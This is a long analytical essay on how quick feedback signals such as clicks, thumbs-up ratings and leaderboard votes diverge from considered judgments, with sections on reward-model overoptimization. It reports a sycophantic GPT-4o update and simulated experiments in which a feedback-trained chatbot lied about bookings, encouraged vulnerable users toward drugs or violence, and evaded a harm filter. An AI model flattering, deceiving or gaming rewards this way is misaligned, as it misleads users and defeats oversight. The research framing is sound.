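Some of the best evidence on how users respond over longer periods comes from advertising. Adding ads to a page usually brings more clicks at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning on Google's search pages in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, using trials that usually lasted about three months.

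An ordinary A/B test, which shows two randomly chosen groups different versions of a page, cannot separate the immediate effect of extra advertisements from any change in the users. Hohnhold and colleagues isolated the change in the users by showing both groups the same page after the test. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what they had experienced during the test.

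Waiting until the end is slow, so they also found a way to track the learning as it happened. Each day, they showed the altered page to a new random group who had almost always seen the normal one, and compared this group with people who had seen the altered page for weeks. Both groups saw the same advertisements that day, so the difference between them was again due to learning.

A study of ten changes to how many advertisements Google showed and how it ranked them found that people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level and stayed there. People became less willing to click when the advertisements were worse and more willing when they were better. The same learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

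This kind of learning can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose extra ads raise total clicks by 30% at first, but users eventually become 30% less willing to click on any ad. Total clicks then end up 9% lower than before (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91), though a two-week trial would probably have recorded a gain. Google found strong long-term effects on phones and cut the number of ads there by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

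The trials used short-term behavior as a proxy for long-term behavior and did not measure considered judgment. People who ignore advertisements may still be satisfied with the search engine. The trials do establish that users can change in response to optimization, and that a test can end too soon to detect the change. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that the trials couldn't capture how advertisers or publishers would respond, because random groups of users all draw on the same supply of content.

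YouTube reports that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. The gain is small, but it suggests that the earlier ranking had promoted these videos more than would maximize watch time.

Adding survey answers to a ranking can also increase engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Meta's older rules for identifying videos that matched viewers' interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A new model trained on survey answers raised precision to 63.2%.

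Meta then modestly boosted videos that the model predicted were a good match and demoted those it predicted were a poor one. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The old ranking had therefore fallen short on engagement, its own measure, as well as on satisfaction.

The rise in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meta evaluated the new ranking with the same survey question it had used to train the model. Ratings would probably have risen somewhat whether or not the answers matched what people would want on reflection. The increase in engagement is a partial check, since it didn't depend on the survey, but engagement is the kind of measure the survey was supposed to correct.

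Meta reported only one version of the new ranking, not a series that gave the survey increasing weight. Facebook had tested its 2018 metric at various strengths before launch. Such tests could locate a turning point, but Metz's account of the documents doesn't include the results. The public evidence that better optimization widens the gap is therefore mainly theory and YouTube's experience with clicks.

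### Stated and revealed preferences

People who defend clicks as a measure can reply that surveys are no better. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report. Someone who says she wants documentaries but watches comedies every evening may really prefer comedies. She gives up an hour to watch one, but she can claim to like documentaries without giving up anything, and the claim makes her look good, even to herself.

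The study of values on X is especially open to this objection. People answering a questionnaire about general principles may describe the person they would like to be. They may also want to see some posts that conflict with their values. A person who cares about nature may want to read a politician's argument for drilling in a national park because she opposes the drilling. Epstein speculated to 404 Media that many people care about seeing diverse content, though he said he had no data on it.

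In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people choose which values their own X feeds should emphasize. Across 188 feeds, the value-based order was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts. But a ranking based only on values ignores whether a post is funny, recent or about a hobby, so the low correlation doesn't prove that X was showing people the wrong things. In the experiments, participants had to identify the feed that reflected their chosen values, which doesn't show that they would prefer to use it.

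Asking about a particular post, as Milli and colleagues did, leaves less room for flattering generalities and doesn't depend on memory, since the post is on the screen. But someone rating about twenty tweets in a row judges each one quickly, and tired participants may stop reading carefully. Asking later allows time for regret but relies on people remembering what they saw. Facebook's surveys about the quality of the whole feed also relied on memory, while thumbs-up ratings of chatbots are mostly quick judgments.

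Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, choosing each participant's ten highest-rated tweets from the twenty or so in the study. This selection contained less anger and partisan hostility than the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

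This may be a limitation of the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected, or it may be what people really want. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference rather than a reflex. If so, a feed could match its users' considered judgments and still be bad for public debate. Closing the label gap would not solve that problem, because considered judgments measure what each user wants, not what is good for everyone else.

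Ranking by survey answers also changes what those answers mean. If five-star ratings determined which videos people saw, creators would have a reason to ask for them, just as ranking by clicks gave them a reason to write misleading titles. Surveys have probably avoided much of this problem so far because platforms survey only a small share of viewers and combine the answers with many other signals.

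Clicks overrate content that is hard to resist, while surveys overrate content that people like to think they enjoy. Because the two measures fail in different ways, a disagreement between them is informative, and a video that does well on both is a safer choice than one that does well on either alone. Meta's trial shows that a platform can sometimes find more videos that do well on both without losing engagement.

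Return visits are a third signal. Milli and colleagues cite a method by Agarwal and colleagues that infers reflective preferences from when people come back to a platform. A Facebook employee relied on a similar idea in a training video for the 2018 change, saying "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But people also return out of habit or because their friends are there, so a platform could keep its users for years while showing them posts they would rather not see.

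## Ratings and leaderboards for AI assistants

Chatbot developers also collect quick labels from the people who use their products. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and visitors to public voting sites choose between answers from two chatbots. Developers use these labels as rewards in training and to help decide which version to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

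In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other reward signals OpenAI used in training.

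| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behavior | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI relied on the trial rather than the testers' impressions, but the trial was a weak check on this change. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn better ratings would tend to do well whether or not its answers had improved.

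OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early usage, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. So at least some users noticed the flattery once millions of people had the update. Perhaps flattery becomes tiresome only after several conversations, or perhaps the people who complained were not the kind who press the thumbs-up button, but OpenAI's accounts don't include enough information to tell.

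OpenAI was tentative about the cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account three days later, it said it believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

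The model scored well on OpenAI's quick measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained on less of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, or none of it, so this case can't show how much of the flattery came from that signal or whether giving it less weight would have improved the model.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

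### What voters reward

The best-known voting site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site then fits a score S to each model so that, ignoring ties,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Collecting more votes would not remove a preference that voters share for something other than quality.

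Length is the clearest candidate for a style feature that affects votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to the rating formula in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. For each vote, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths, which gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. They did the same for headings, bold text and lists, and estimated how much each feature contributed to winning. A model's adjusted score reflects how often it wins after allowing for these features.

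Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also examined emojis and tone, using a language model to classify tone. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. Emojis had almost no effect. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same win rate as a model with a 100-point lead, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers usually lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

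These figures don't prove that voters are making mistakes. Explaining the steps of a solution makes an answer longer and better, so adjusting for length may discount some real quality along with the padding. Li and colleagues call their analysis observational for this reason and hoped to run randomized trials. Neither analysis measured whether the winning answers were correct.

Voters can prefer a wrong answer. Surge AI describes a vote for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI sells human-labeled data and so has a commercial interest in criticizing volunteers, and one example can't show how often voters prefer wrong answers.

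### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. They had access to a different version from the one that had competed. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and added the public version to the site. When it later adjusted the ranking for style and tone, the customized version dropped.

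*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A company could test many models privately and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers. If the variants are random draws, picking the best of 27 applies at most 2.3 nats of optimization, which is mild compared with the simulations of reward models. But each variant may already have been trained on human preferences, in which case the selection adds to that earlier optimization.

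Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation but reported it inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. They also entered real models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them.

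Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed variants differ, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also noted that the uncertainty ranges of the identical copies overlapped. That objection is sound, because the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 15, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. But the 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is about 2.2 times its standard error, which suggests that voters preferred one of them.

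*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site, gives two possible reasons for the top-scoring variant's result. The variant may have been lucky in its votes, an advantage that disappears as new votes arrive. Or people may really prefer it, in which case the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model. The Decoder reported that the site's operators made the same case publicly, calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

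This defense treats voters' preferences as the goal. If they are a proxy, we have to split the second reason again, because a variant can win votes through better answers or a more appealing style. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality, style and luck contribute independently to a variant's measured score, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5 points. The score then has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the best of 27 variants scores about 30 points above average. About 13 of those points come from quality, 13 from style and 3 from luck. Collecting new votes on that variant would remove the 3 points from luck but not the 13 from style.

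Selection still improves quality here, as in the earlier examples with independent normal errors. Nobody outside Meta can check whether selection improved quality for Llama 4, because the private variants' scores and answers aren't public.

Companies can also train models on data from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain in human votes. The result still suggests that the skills that win on ArenaHard are partly specific to that test.

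### New rules for the leaderboard

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its policy in force from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows any company to test several unreleased variants, as capacity allows, and to withdraw them. The site marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

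Arena's rules now address cases like Llama 4's more directly. A company that wants a score before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other repairs:

| Date | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Filter for users with anomalous voting patterns | Arbitrary votes |
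| September 2025 | "Preliminary" label | Lucky scores from private tests |
| May 2026 | Adjustments for votes cast during ordinary chats | Voters favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier answers |
| June 2026 | Separate leaderboard for AI agents, based on signals such as file downloads, retries and disapproval | Reliance on votes alone |

The new agent leaderboard soon had a problem too. Its steerability measure gave a model credit only for fixing a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to count every turn that it could judge. Replacing votes with behavior had introduced a different proxy with a different flaw, as had happened when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time.

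### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice live with the consequences of its answer, which leaderboard voters seldom do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed Claude moral judgments or important personal decisions. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence services were following them, and in others it wrote complete messages for a user to send to a romantic partner.

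Severe cases were rare. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases of some kind.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk and across all topics.

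The pattern changed when conversations showed signs that harm had already occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't really theirs. Some had sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of them went on believing it. Asking people later therefore helps only if they have discovered the problem by then. The shoppers in the hindsight experiment learned whether their television had the right feature, but a person who falsely believes they are being followed may never get such a clear correction.

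Part of the contrast comes from the method, because the classifier identified many harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who express regret seldom give a thumbs-up. The ratings before and after also came from different conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The study therefore shows that risky conversations can be popular without showing that the risk made them popular.

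Sharma and colleagues also tested whether selecting for approval makes disempowering answers more common. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied best-of-n selection. To rank the answers, they used a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This is moderately reassuring about this preference model, though choosing among 32 answers is mild optimization and the model that graded the answers was noisy.

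Flattery can also affect what people do after a chat. In a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people who had discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship. A rating given at the end of the chat would miss this harm, much of which falls on the other person in the conflict, who never sees the conversation.

### Training on simulated users

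Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used language models to play the users and repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on conversations with especially good or bad simulated ratings. The conversations covered therapy, political questions, bookings and advice about risky actions.

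Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with safety training. In the booking task, the software failed, but the user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the therapy task, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted support for them.

Not every therapy user would reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At that share, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

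Adding safety examples did little to prevent this, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to deceptively talking users out of them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The simulated users were instructed to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. Ratings from real users have since provided part of the answer. About five months later, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to GPT-4o's training and got a more sycophantic model, though it changed several other things at the same time. Sharma and colleagues found that real users rated risky conversations favorably, but they didn't train a chatbot on those ratings. Neither case tested whether a chatbot trained on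 real ratings learns to single out vulnerable people.

### Why users' ratings may fail before annotators' labels

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to leave their partner, then rates the answer, is rating a judgment of their own behavior. A paid annotator reading the same exchange has less reason to prefer a flattering answer. The high ratings users gave risky conversations fit this explanation, and many of those users were actively seeking validation. But Sharma and colleagues didn't have annotators rate the same conversations, so they couldn't measure the difference.

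A chatbot can also use the conversation or stored memories to infer what its user wants to hear, whereas it usually has to appeal to annotators in general. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes annotators harder to manipulate than users, unless the annotators chat with the model themselves. Their experiment shows that a model can target simulated users, but it includes no annotators for comparison.

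A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the user liked the answer because it was correct, kind or short. A company can't train and supervise millions of users as Stiennon and colleagues did their labelers. A filter like Arena's removes people who vote oddly, so it doesn't catch a mistake that many users share. No one has measured how much this difference between users and trained labelers matters.

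Most users don't rate most answers, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one each satisfy 700 of every 1,000 readers, and 5% of the dissatisfied readers give each answer a thumbs-down. Because praise makes people want to respond, 6% of the satisfied readers give the flattering answer a thumbs-up, compared with 2% for the honest one. The flattering answer then gets 74% positive ratings and the honest one 48%, although they satisfied equally many people.

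The mix of raters can also change as a chatbot improves. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't identify the cause. They suggest that better models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer users complained about those and personal conversations became a larger share of the rated ones. If so, a developer who kept training on thumbs data would gradually give more weight to the conversations in which approval is least reliable.

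Users often find out whether an answer worked, which gives them one advantage over annotators. A programmer who has run the code knows more than a labeler who has only read it. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' ratings may therefore be more reliable than annotators' labels on tasks where failure is quick and obvious, and less reliable on personal advice.

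## What predicts the point of divergence

No one has a reliable formula for how far developers can optimize against a set of quick labels before considered quality starts to fall. Researchers have tested several possible predictors, but they usually measure how good the optimized model is rather than when its quality starts to fall. Most of their experiments also measure only the model gap.

| Candidate predictor | Gap it bears on | How well it predicts divergence |
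|---|---|---|
| Agreement before optimization | Both | Poorly, because a rare error hardly affects it |
| Number of labels | Model gap | More labels raise the peak, by less and less |
| Reward model's held-out accuracy | Mostly the model gap | Well for mild best-of-n, unreliably for reinforcement learning |
| Size of the error tail | Mostly the model gap | Well in theory, with little sign of it in real reward models |
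| Shared errors that the system can reach | Both | Directly, but developers can seldom measure them in advance |
| What the judge can see, and for how long | Label gap | It clearly matters, but no study has used it to locate a turning point |
| Distance from the labeled outputs | Mostly the model gap | Usefully within one setup, poorly across setups |
| Method of optimization | Both | It changes where the peak falls and which errors matter |

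### Initial agreement and the number of labels

If independent normal noise were the only error, agreement before optimization would be an excellent predictor. When quick and considered judgments agree on a share a of pairs, the fraction of an above-average quick score that reflects real quality is

sin²(π(a − ½))

This gives 0.5 for 75% agreement and 0.9 for 90%. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) computed the same relationship numerically and compared it with best-of-n results from simulated judges. (This is not the team that tested whether RLHF misleads human evaluators.) Some reward models fell far from the predicted curve. The gold score hardly declined under any proxy with one gold model but declined under nearly all of them with another, even when the proxies had similar accuracy.

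In Gans's three-output example, the reward ranked 92% of differing pairs correctly, but quality began to fall after only four drafts.

The limited human evidence supports the same conclusion. In the experiments on misleading answers, evaluators were initially more accurate on programs than on reading questions, but their errors on programs still rose substantially after the model was trained. Those experiments cover only three cases, too few to establish a rule.

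Collecting more labels mainly narrows the model gap, and the returns diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues found that the peak grows only with the logarithm or square root of the number of comparisons. If the labels contain systematic mistakes, more of them can also help a model copy those mistakes, as the weak-to-strong experiments showed.

### Accuracy of the reward model on held-out data

The direct way to test a reward model is to run full RLHF training with it and evaluate the resulting chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitively expensive and instead predicts the outcome from cheaper tests of human preference and correctness. Most benchmarks are even simpler and measure how often a reward model picks the better of several pre-written answers.

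Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence for their guess that two reward models with the same held-out error would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

Wen and Lou's team tested the idea with ten reward models trained on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped at random. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold-score gain from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten models, so they are far from independent. Random flips are also a fairly harmless kind of error, so accuracy could be a worse predictor with real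 labels.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *RewardBench 2*. Most questions in their benchmark offer one correct answer and three wrong ones. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each model to choose among 16 drafts on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on the seven tests. The benchmark and the tests both used mostly checkable answers, so this figure also reflects some mistakes that reward models learn from their labels. But choosing among 16 drafts applies only a little optimization, at most 1.8 nats.

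The pattern was less clear with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a chatbot against each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores for a reward model predicted a poor chatbot, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good chatbots, which averaged around 60 on the nine tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had a different base model from the chatbot or were trained on different prompts, did much worse.

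Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results show how good the chatbot got, but not how soon it peaked. Two reward models could tie on this measure even if only one of them ruined the chatbot soon after the peak.

#### Predicting overoptimization itself

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to predict a quantity closer to the turning point. They fitted Gao's best-of-n formula to the true score, f, and the proxy score, g, at each value of x, the square root of the KL divergence. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

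γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

The tests of γ covered 14 public reward models and 500 mathematics problems, with up to 1,024 drafts per problem. The true score was either a strong reward model's score or the correctness of the answer. The version based on correctness covers both gaps. A higher γ went with worse results, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation after PPO. But γ doesn't locate the turning point, because the two curves separate from the first step even under harmless noise.

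Each reward model had to score more than 500,000 answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict γ with less computation. They compared 16 test designs. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that four of them explained when γ was based on correctness.

| What the reward model had to compare | Drafts from a mathematics model | Drafts from a general model |
|---|---|---|
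| One human solution with one wrong answer from a GPT-4 without RLHF | 3% | 1% |
| One correct machine-written solution with three restyled versions of a wrong answer | 21% | 7% |
| One correct machine-written solution with three wrong answers from various models | 92% | 74% |
| Three correct answers with three wrong ones, all from various models | 94% | 84% |

The original RewardBench used the design in the first row for mathematics. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well using length or style alone. Tests with answers from many models made such shortcuts less useful.

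The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained about 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark solely to match γ. The difference is weak evidence because the sample was only 14 reward models, but γ was measured using best-of-n sampling, and there is no obvious reason it should predict PPO results perfectly.

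#### Right answers that teach badly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. A reward model that scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but it gives a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that when rewards vary little across a chatbot's likely answers, training is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. The lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10.

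In the main experiment, researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot against proxies of differing accuracy and against a perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to train against, and the comparison covered only a few reward models.

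These correlations concern speed, since high variance moves a chatbot quickly in whatever direction the reward model favors, which may bring the turning point sooner. In the same experiment, some proxies beat the gold model during the first few passes, but their gains leveled off earlier and could reverse with longer training. The best reward model also differed between chatbots, so no single ranking of reward models could be right for all of them.

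Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper contrast between two reward models whose scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Both were language models that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. The researchers trained a copy of the same chatbot against each one, and reward rose steadily in both runs. One chatbot kept improving on tests of coding, science and other skills, while the other's performance collapsed.

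The reward model behind the collapse had unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for the other reward model. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but do so because the reply has bullet points. A chatbot trained with that reward model could then earn reward by using bullet points, even without being sympathetic.

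Training a reward model on labels alone can make its reasons less sound even as its accuracy improves. In one case, accuracy on a benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to judge whether other reasons matched them. Gemini got the best score, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini, although the researchers checked Gemini's verdicts against human annotators. One pair of reward models is also too few to tell how often the measure would predict a collapse.

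A reward model's accuracy seems to predict its results under optimization least well where people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. The benchmark's ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two older benchmarks had weaker correlations.

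A benchmark can therefore help a developer reject poor reward models, but a high score doesn't tell the developer when to stop training.

### Error tails and errors within reach

In theory, heavy-tailed errors can undo all the gains from optimization, but Kwa and colleagues found that rewards looked mostly normally distributed in the two reward models they examined. A developer can't learn much about one-in-a-million errors from 10,000 sampled outputs.

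A more useful predictor may be how often the system produces bad outputs that the proxy ranks highest. If they make up a fraction f of its outputs, best-of-n selects one with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which reaches one half when n is about 0.69/f. For a flaw in 2% of outputs, that is 34 drafts, or 2.6 nats of KL divergence. For a flaw 200 times rarer, in one output in 10,000, it is about 6,900 drafts, or 7.8 nats, which is only about five nats more.

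The calculation applies equally to a reward model's quirk and to an error that most raters share. It is less useful for reinforcement learning, which can move in small steps towards outputs that the starting model would almost never produce.

### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can look for some of these errors by training several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. If an answer gets a 9 from one model and a 4 from the others, the 9 is probably a quirk of that model. The developer can then use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

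Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied ensembles of reward models as a remedy, in simulations like Gao's (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors.

The limitation follows from what disagreement measures. For two reward models with scores R₁ and R₂,

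R₁ − R₂ = (R₁ − Q) − (R₂ − Q)

Disagreement between two reward models doesn't depend on the considered judgment, C, so it gives no information about the label gap. It also leaves out any part of the model gap that the two models share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that users tend to prefer long answers and that reward models pick up this bias. Five reward models trained on those users' labels could all overrate a padded answer and show no disagreement.

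High disagreement is thus a good reason to collect more labels, but low disagreement is a poor reason to keep optimizing.

### What the judge can see, and for how long

The strongest evidence about the label gap comes from people who judged with limited information or time. Shoppers who didn't yet know what they had bought, translators who saw only single sentences, and evaluators who had ten minutes per program all missed important problems.

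Proxy labels are likely to diverge from considered judgments when raters can't check something that affects quality and the system can change it without their noticing. How early the divergence would start is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to train several systems on labels collected under different time limits, then have careful judges rate each system at several stages of training.

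### Distance and method of optimization

A reward model is usually most reliable on outputs like those in its training data. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, one reward model was trained only on the chatbot's own outputs and another only on an off-the-shelf dataset.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on the chatbot's own outputs | Accuracy on stock outputs |
|---|---|---|
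| Chatbot's own outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Stock outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark made of stock outputs would have favored the reward model that was worse at judging this chatbot. The paper found that reward models with this profile tended to be poor teachers and to cause reward hacking.

Wen and Lou's team found that the source of the test answers mattered less than their quality. Testing reward models on answers from the chatbot being optimized predicted PPO results slightly better than the standard benchmark did (0.65 against 0.61), but predicted best-of-n results worse (0.64 against 0.75). The most informative pairs for PPO compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one. This makes sense if PPO optimizes more strongly, because more of the choices that matter are then between good answers.

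KL divergence measures how far the outputs have moved, but the same KL divergence can have different effects on the proxy and on quality. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either one. A small, targeted change can affect them much more. A KL limit that worked in one training setup may therefore not work in another, as with the switch from best-of-n to reinforcement learning.

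### Relabeling during training

If distance from the labeled outputs causes the problem, new labels on current outputs should postpone the turning point. Gao's formula can be used to estimate the delay. With k equal rounds of labeling and training, the gold score peaks at d = k × exp(α/β − 1), which is k times as far as with a single reward model. KL divergence is the square of d, so with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at about 20 nats for one round and 80 for two.

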